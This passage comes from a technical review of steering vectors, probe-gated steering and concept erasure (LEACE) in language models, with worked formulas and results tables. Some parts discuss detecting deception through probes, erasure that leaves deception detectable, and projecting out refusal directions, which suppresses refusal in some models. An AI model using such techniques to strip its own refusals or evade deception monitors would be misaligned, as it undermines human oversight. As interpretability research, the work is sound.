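Sampling error explains little of this. The team used 250 training examples per vector. The corrected stability estimates given earlier for these datasets imply that each vector has a cosine of roughly 0.94 or more with the one that unlimited examples would give, so a fixed-length push would lose about 6% of its effect at most. A more likely cause is that the effective direction differs between inputs. If gᵢ is the gradient for input i, the effect of adding v is v·gᵢ. Even if v is a perfect estimate of the average direction, the effect has the wrong sign for any input whose gradient is more than 90 degrees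 from v.

Two of Braun and colleagues' findings fit this explanation. Steering was stronger and more reliable on datasets where the activation differences for individual training examples pointed in similar directions. It also worked better where the positive and negative examples were well separated along the mean difference. Researchers can check both properties of a dataset before steering.

The second finding is compatible with the evidence that probe quality is a poor guide to steering, because the comparisons are different. Braun and colleagues compared concepts, keeping the layer and method the same. A concept whose examples separate cleanly along the mean difference is probably easier to steer, but for a given concept, the direction or layer with the highest AUROC may not steer best.

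Prompt wording affected the vectors much more than the results. Vectors for the same dataset from different prompt types had cosines of 0.07–0.86, but no prompt type was consistently better. This is possible because, by the square-root rule, two equally effective vectors with unrelated sideways parts could have a cosine of 0.07 with each other if each has a cosine of only 0.26 with the effective direction. Such vectors might still have quite different side effects, which Braun and colleagues did not measure.

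In the follow-up thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun concludes that a single added vector is too simple to approximate behaviours that models often represent non-linearly. The earlier paper also raises the possibility that the training examples don't isolate one behaviour. A dataset that mixes several behaviours under one label would also produce scattered differences, even if the model represented each behaviour along a single direction. Fixing the first problem would require a more flexible steering method, while fixing the second would require better data. These results all come from multiple-choice answers by one fairly old model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, so the percentages may differ for newer models and longer responses.

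### Can sparse autoencoders remove the noise?

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, tried to improve the direction. They split each activation into features with a sparse autoencoder, find the k features that best distinguish positive from negative examples, multiply the activity of those features by a factor m of 10 to 100, and convert the result back into an activation. They then compute the mean difference, or train a probe, on these altered activations.

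Despite the name, the method doesn't remove anything. If Δaⱼ is the average difference in feature j between the two classes, and dⱼ is that feature's direction, the new mean difference is

Δμ + (m − 1) Σ Δaⱼdⱼ,

where the sum covers the selected features. Everything in the original Δμ is still there, but the selected features now have far more weight. If these features represent the concept, the angle with the effective direction should shrink. If role-play accompanied deception in the training data, the method could just as easily select a role-play feature and amplify it.

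Zhao and colleagues tested steering on six concepts, including sycophancy and political leaning, with 50 prompts per concept. They measured how much steering increased the share of responses that a language model judged to show the desired behaviour.

| Model and original method | Gain from denoising, by concept | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mean difference | 2 to 16 points | 6.7 points |
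| Llama-3.1-8B, logistic regression | 4 to 14 points | 9.0 points |
| Gemma-2-2B, mean difference | −2 to 4 points | 1.0 point |
| Gemma-2-2B, logistic regression | 0 to 14 points | 3.7 points |

The paper's summary gives the gains as 4–16%, but the gains for Llama start at 2 points, and five of the 12 comparisons for Gemma show no gain or a loss. With 50 prompts, each response counts for 2 points. If two methods gave different outcomes on 10 prompts, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points, so most of the individual gains could be luck. The consistency of the Llama results is more convincing, since all 12 comparisons favoured the new method.

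However, the choice of settings could account for part of this advantage. For Llama, Zhao and colleagues tried seven values of k, five values of m, and different steering strengths. If they picked the best combination on the same 50 prompts, the new method had many more chances than the original to score well by chance.

The comparison also didn't hold side effects constant. Multiplying features by up to 100 can make the vector much longer, so some of the gain could come from its greater length rather than a better direction. The responses stayed about as relevant to the topic, which is somewhat reassuring, but a relevance score can miss changes in unrelated behaviour.

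In another experiment on three concepts, the researchers amplified features outside the selected set. Steering usually got worse, though in some cases it worked about as well as before, which suggests that the choice of features matters at least some of the time. The vectors came from 290 to 4,000 examples, so sampling error was probably already modest. A test with only ten or twenty examples, where directions are much noisier, would show more clearly whether sparse autoencoders can reduce this error.

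## What happens when an imperfect probe decides when to steer or what to remove?

Steering only when a probe detects a problem can prevent most of the harm that steering does to inputs that needed no change. But the problems the probe misses go uncorrected, and when problems are rare, steering only the flagged inputs can still do more harm than good. Errors in the direction matter more when removing a concept than when adding one. A direction whose cosine similarity to the correct one is 0.9 gives 90% of the steering effect, but projecting it out leaves 19% of the concept's component. Numbers below that aren't attributed to a study are calculated.

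### The average effect of a gate

Suppose a model answers a share π of questions wrongly. Steering corrects a share B of the wrong answers and spoils a share C of the right ones. Steering every input changes accuracy by

πB − (1 − π)C.

Now let a probe with recall r and false positive rate f decide when to steer. If its mistakes have nothing to do with how an input responds to steering, the change is

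πrB − (1 − π)fC.

The benefit of steering is multiplied by the probe's recall, and the harm by its false positive rate. The table uses the probe with d = 2 from the first section, which has a recall of 76% and a false positive rate of 10%. Steering corrects 40% of wrong answers and makes 10% of right answers wrong.

| Answers that are wrong | Steer everything | Steer flagged inputs |
|---|---|---|
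| 60% | +20.0 points | +17.8 points |
| 30% | +5.0 points | +8.4 points |
| 10% | −5.0 points | +2.1 points |
| 1% | −9.5 points | −0.7 points |

Gating is the best of the three options, including doing nothing, when between about 3% and 48% of answers are wrong. Above that range, the missed corrections outweigh the harm the gate prevents. Below it, false alarms do more harm than the corrections do good. Raising the threshold to 2.5 makes the effect positive when 1% of answers are wrong, but only by 0.06 points, because the probe then catches just 31% of the errors.

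The result also depends on which errors the probe flags. Suppose steering corrects 30% of the errors the probe flags and 72% of those it misses, so it still corrects 40% of errors overall. At 30% prevalence, the gain from gating then falls from 8.4 points to 6.1.

### Repairing errors in a list of pairs

In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) tested a gate on a synthetic task with a single correct answer. Each prompt pairs nouns with action words at random, adds irrelevant text, and asks for the word that belongs to one noun. Matching a name to its attribute is called binding. With eight pairs, a probe found the right word in about 32% of the cases that models got wrong, averaged over 14 models, compared with 12.5% for a random choice among the listed words.

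For the repair, the researchers used six pairs and steered only when the probe's answer differed from the model's. The steering vector pointed from the average activation for the model's answer towards the average for the probe's answer. Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by an average of 16.8 points (95% interval 6.6 to 28.0). The table shows four of these models. The last column gives the share of wrong answers repaired when they steered towards the correct answer instead of the probe's.

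| Model | Accuracy before | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy | Repaired with correct target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% | 67% | 7% | +43.0 points | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 31% | 36% | +9.5 points | 94% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25% | 10% | 14% | +4.0 points | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89% | 52% | 6% | +0.7 points | 100% |

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probe limits the repair, since steering works well when it has the correct target. In DeepSeek-Coder, the steering is weak. Qwen2.5-14B shows the effect of error prevalence, because the gate repaired half of the errors but spoiled almost as many right answers as it repaired, for a net gain of three answers out of 400. A random direction of the same length repaired only 2–18% of errors across the eight models, so most of the improvement in the best cases came from the choice of direction.

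Ravulapalli and colleagues also tried writing the probe's answer into the prompt, either every time or only when the detector flagged an error.

| Model | Answers wrong before | Change, every time | Change, flagged only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 79% | +40 points | +35 points |
| Pythia-1.4B | 77% | +25 points | +21 points |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 72% | +41 points | +42 points |
| OLMo-2-7B | 30% | +12 points | +16 points |
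| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | +11 points | +13 points |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 6% | −5 points | −3 points |

Gating did worse in the two models with the most errors and better in the rest. The formula predicts this pattern, although the models also differ in other ways. In the most accurate model, not intervening worked best.

The activation repair needs tuning for each model. In a second implementation with a fixed layer and strength, it repaired at most 19% of errors in four models outside the Pythia family. Even with the correct target, it repaired only 13–38% of errors in those models. It is not yet known whether the method works for answers longer than one word.

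### Probe-gated abstention on PopQA

Sadeghi and Becker added a gate to their steering towards "unknown", which they tested on general-knowledge questions from the PopQA dataset. A probe read the activations before the model answered and predicted whether it could answer correctly. They steered the model only on questions that the probe predicted it couldn't answer correctly. They had decided in advance that the gate should keep at least 80% of the extra abstentions on uncertain errors, while causing at most half as many abstentions on questions the model had answered correctly. They compared this gate with one based on the entropy of the first answer token.

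| Model | Probe gate: benefit kept | Probe gate: harm remaining | Entropy gate: benefit kept | Entropy gate: harm remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 65% | 33% | 90% | 46% |
| Qwen | 84% | 29% | 76% | 43% |
| Gemma | 95% | 80% | 98% | 80% |

The probe gate passed only in Qwen, and the entropy gate passed only in Llama. Both failed in Gemma, but that result is weak evidence about the gates, because steering Gemma lost only 5 of 644 correct answers without a gate and 4 with either one.

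A gate should also do better than steering everything more weakly. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared the probe gate with ungated steering at a strength that lost just as many correct answers. Abstention on uncertain errors rose by 29 points with the gate and 25 without it in Llama, 25 and 12 in Qwen, and 17 and 15 in Gemma. On this test, gating helped in all three models, but the advantage was large only in Qwen.

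A probe's mistakes can also be related to how inputs respond to steering. If the probe flags a tenth of the correctly answered questions, a tenth of the harm should remain under the simple formula. With a threshold set to flag about that many, the share that actually remained was 41% in Llama, 36% in Qwen and 80% in Gemma. The probe apparently flags the correct answers that steering spoils most easily, perhaps because the model was unsure of them.

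The same tendency helps with wrong answers. The entropy gate flagged 78%, 63% and 88% of uncertain errors in the three models but kept 90%, 76% and 98% of the benefit. False positive rates and recall therefore can't replace directly measuring the gate's effect on accuracy.

### A gate that is almost always open

A gate can fail because it reads activations unlike those in its training data. In a test on 300 medical questions in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), constant steering corrected 39 wrong answers but made 63 right ones wrong, which lowered accuracy by 8 points. The best gates kept accuracy about the same as without steering, and none reliably improved it.

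The probe was trained on activations at the last token, but the gate applied it to every token as the model wrote. The probe predicted that the answer was probably wrong at 93% of those tokens, so the gate behaved a lot like constant steering. Even with a much stricter threshold, the gate steered 61% of them.

A gate may also reduce harm just because it steers less often. To test this, researchers can compare it with a gate that switches steering off at random equally often. *VERS* (2026) uses this control for steering that shortens a model's reasoning. The probe gate did not steer at 27.8% of the possible points, and the random gate did not steer at 28.2%. A gate was a natural choice there because the directions built from redundant doubts and from useful ones were nearly the same, with cosines of 0.98–0.99, so changing the direction could hardly spare the useful doubts.

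### How MERA decides when and how hard to steer

In *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025) use the probe to set the steering strength as well. Their method, MERA, has three steps.

They first train a linear probe at each layer to predict the model's error, defined as one minus the probability the model gives to the correct label. For an activation h, the predicted error is w·h, where w is the probe's weight vector.

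They then choose a target α for the predicted error. If w·h is already at or below α, the method leaves the activation alone. Otherwise, it adds the shortest vector that brings the prediction down to α:

v = ((α − w·h) / ‖w‖²) w.

For example, suppose the predicted error is 0.8, the target is 0.3 and w has length 0.5. The method adds −2w, a vector of length 1. If the predicted error were 0.4, the added vector would be a fifth as long.

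The last step is to check whether this actually helps. The formula guarantees a lower predicted error, not a lower actual one, and a probe's weights can be a poor steering direction. Hedström and colleagues therefore try about ten values of α on separate labelled examples and measure the change in accuracy. They keep a value only if the gain exceeds

√(ln(2K/δ) / (2N)),

where K is the number of values tried, N is the number of examples and δ is the accepted risk of a mistake. With ten values, 250 examples and a risk of 1%, the gain must exceed 12 percentage points. If no value passes, MERA doesn't steer at all.

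This margin is valid for a quantity between 0 and 1, but the change in accuracy on each example can range from −1 to 1, so a strict guarantee would need a margin twice as large. The guarantee also depends on later inputs resembling the calibration examples.

The tests covered 60 combinations of six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, five classification or multiple-choice datasets, and two ways of reading the answer. An improvement's score is the share of the remaining errors it removes, so a rise in accuracy from 80% to 90% scores 0.5. MERA improved 24 combinations by 0.10 to 0.87, left 34 unchanged, and made two worse by 0.01. Only three of the 24 improvements were on the two datasets of school and professional exam questions.

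The calibration step also protected against a bad steering vector. Steering at a fixed strength with the weights of a logistic regression probe produced scores from −1.00 (accuracy fell to zero) to +0.88. With MERA's rule, the same kind of probe never reduced accuracy, but its largest gain was 0.21. MERA abstained from steering in the case where fixed steering had scored +0.88.

It is harder to tell how much of MERA's advantage over ordinary mean-difference steering comes from its threshold, because MERA intervened at every layer and token while the baseline used one selected layer. Hedström and colleagues also warn that correcting errors on one task could impair unrelated abilities, which measuring accuracy on that task wouldn't detect.

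### What an inaccurate projection leaves behind

Erasure has no strength to calibrate, so an error in the direction has a more direct effect. Suppose the true mean difference is Δμ, and a researcher projects out an estimated direction v of length 1. The difference between the classes becomes

Δμ − (v·Δμ)v.

If θ is the angle between v and Δμ, the squared length of this remainder is sin²θ times the original. At a cosine of 0.9, 19% is left. Directions built from eight stories per side typically have a cosine of about 0.66 with the true direction, which leaves about 57%. If the model's behaviour depends only on the component along Δμ, the same share of the concept's effect on behaviour remains.

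Even 19% can be enough for a new probe to separate the classes. The gap between them shrinks to sin θ, or 44%, of its original length. If the classes started six standard deviations apart and activations vary equally in all directions, they are still 2.6 standard deviations apart, and a new linear probe could reach an AUROC of 0.97. The original probe would give every input a score of zero, because the projection removed the component that probe measures. Researchers therefore have to train a new probe on the erased activations to check an erasure.

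A change in the data can leave more of a concept direction unremoved than sampling error does. Directions from stories by two language models had a cosine of about 0.87, so projecting out one would leave about 24% of the other's squared length. For evaluation awareness, directions from different prompt wordings had an average cosine of 0.37, so projecting out one would typically leave about 86% of another's squared length.

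### What LEACE guarantees

*LEACE*, the erasure method from the first section, works in three steps. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, projects out the rescaled mean difference, and then reverses the rescaling. For a single yes-or-no concept, the result is

h − Δμ × [Δμᵀ Σₕ⁻¹ (h − μ)] / [Δμᵀ Σₕ⁻¹ Δμ],

where μ is the average activation and Σₕ is the covariance of all activations. The fraction is a classifier score that determines how much to remove, and Δμ is the direction in which to remove it. LEACE thus uses the best classifier's direction to detect the concept and the mean difference to change the activation. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that ordinary projection is the same as LEACE when activations have a mean of zero and vary independently and equally in every dimension.

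The protection against linear classifiers depends on the two classes having equal means after erasure. He, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that LEACE guarantees equal means only on the data used to fit the eraser. On new data, a difference between the means remains, and its squared length after rescaling grows with D/n, where D is the number of dimensions and n is the number of fitting examples.

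If the two classes are the same size and the covariance is known exactly, the squared separation left after erasure is about 4D/n, for D dimensions and n examples. With 4,000 dimensions and 16,000 examples, the classes are still one standard deviation apart, and the best linear probe would have an AUROC of 0.76. With 160,000 examples, the AUROC falls to 0.59. A probe trained on limited data would do worse, so an unsuccessful probe doesn't prove that the erasure is complete.

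Two classes with equal averages can also still differ within groups. Suppose 80% of deceptive conversations are role-play, compared with 20% of honest ones. A score computed from the erased activations starts at 0, rises by 0.6 if the conversation is deceptive, and falls by 1 if it is role-play. Honest and deceptive conversations then both average −0.2. But among role-play conversations, deceptive ones average −0.4 and honest ones −1, so anyone who knows which conversations are role-play can still use the score to detect deception.

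He and colleagues found this problem in vectors that image models computed from chest X-rays. They used LEACE to erase information about whether the patient had a chest tube, which doctors often insert to treat a collapsed lung. A tube was present in 7% of the images. Of those, 88% also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the rest. After erasure, the tube could still be detected from the vectors among patients with the same diagnosis. The erasure had seemed successful because, overall, the vectors predicted the tube less well than the diagnosis alone did.

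They proved that this conflict is unavoidable for linear methods when the concept and the useful label are associated. If a linear classifier can still detect the lung condition, erasure can't remove all linear information about the tube both overall and within each diagnosis. Their alternative removes this information within each diagnosis and leaves the overall association in place.

A model can also recover information that LEACE removed. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports erasing a measure of objects' spatial extent from the residual stream. After one attention step, a linear probe could decode the measure almost as well as without the erasure. LEACE removes linear information at one point in the computation, but later steps can recover it from nonlinear patterns or from other tokens. Language models also use attention, so researchers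 should also test for the concept after later layers.

### Does removing the direction remove the behaviour?

Even if steering along a direction changes a behaviour, the model may not normally rely on that direction. Researchers can test whether it does by projecting the direction out of the activations and seeing whether the behaviour becomes less common. This is sometimes called a necessity check.

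In a 2026 forum post, one researcher reported such checks for refusal and sycophancy. The researcher wrote that every direction could steer the model and that detection reached an AUROC of at least 0.91, although the post's table lists 0.49 for one direction. Projection gave much less consistent results.

| Model and behaviour | Mean difference projected out | Logistic regression direction projected out |
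|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Refusal fell | Refusal fell |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Refusal rose by 3 points | Refusal fell |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Sycophancy fell | No effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Did not reduce refusal | Failed at three of four checkpoints |

The proposed explanation is that the mean difference sometimes consists mostly of a nuisance attribute such as formality. The researcher removed the direction of greatest within-class variation and recalculated the mean difference. The cosine between the old and new directions was 0.54 in Gemma and 0.12 in Mistral. If the new directions are the right ones, projecting out the old ones would leave 71% of the relevant component in Gemma and 99% in Mistral. Projecting out the new direction in Gemma reduced refusal by 17 points. The remaining component can explain why the first attempt failed, but not why it slightly increased refusal.

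The post suggests using the new direction whenever this cosine is below 0.80. A working direction existed in 17 of the 22 cases, and the rule chose one in all 17, but the researcher had set the cutoff using the same cases. They covered few models and only two behaviours, so the rule needs testing on others.

If projecting out a direction leaves the behaviour unchanged, that doesn't prove the direction is irrelevant, because later layers may rebuild it or the model may produce the same behaviour another way. If the behaviour does change, the projection may have damaged the model more generally. Projecting out a random direction with similar variance, and measuring the effect on unrelated outputs, would help rule that out.
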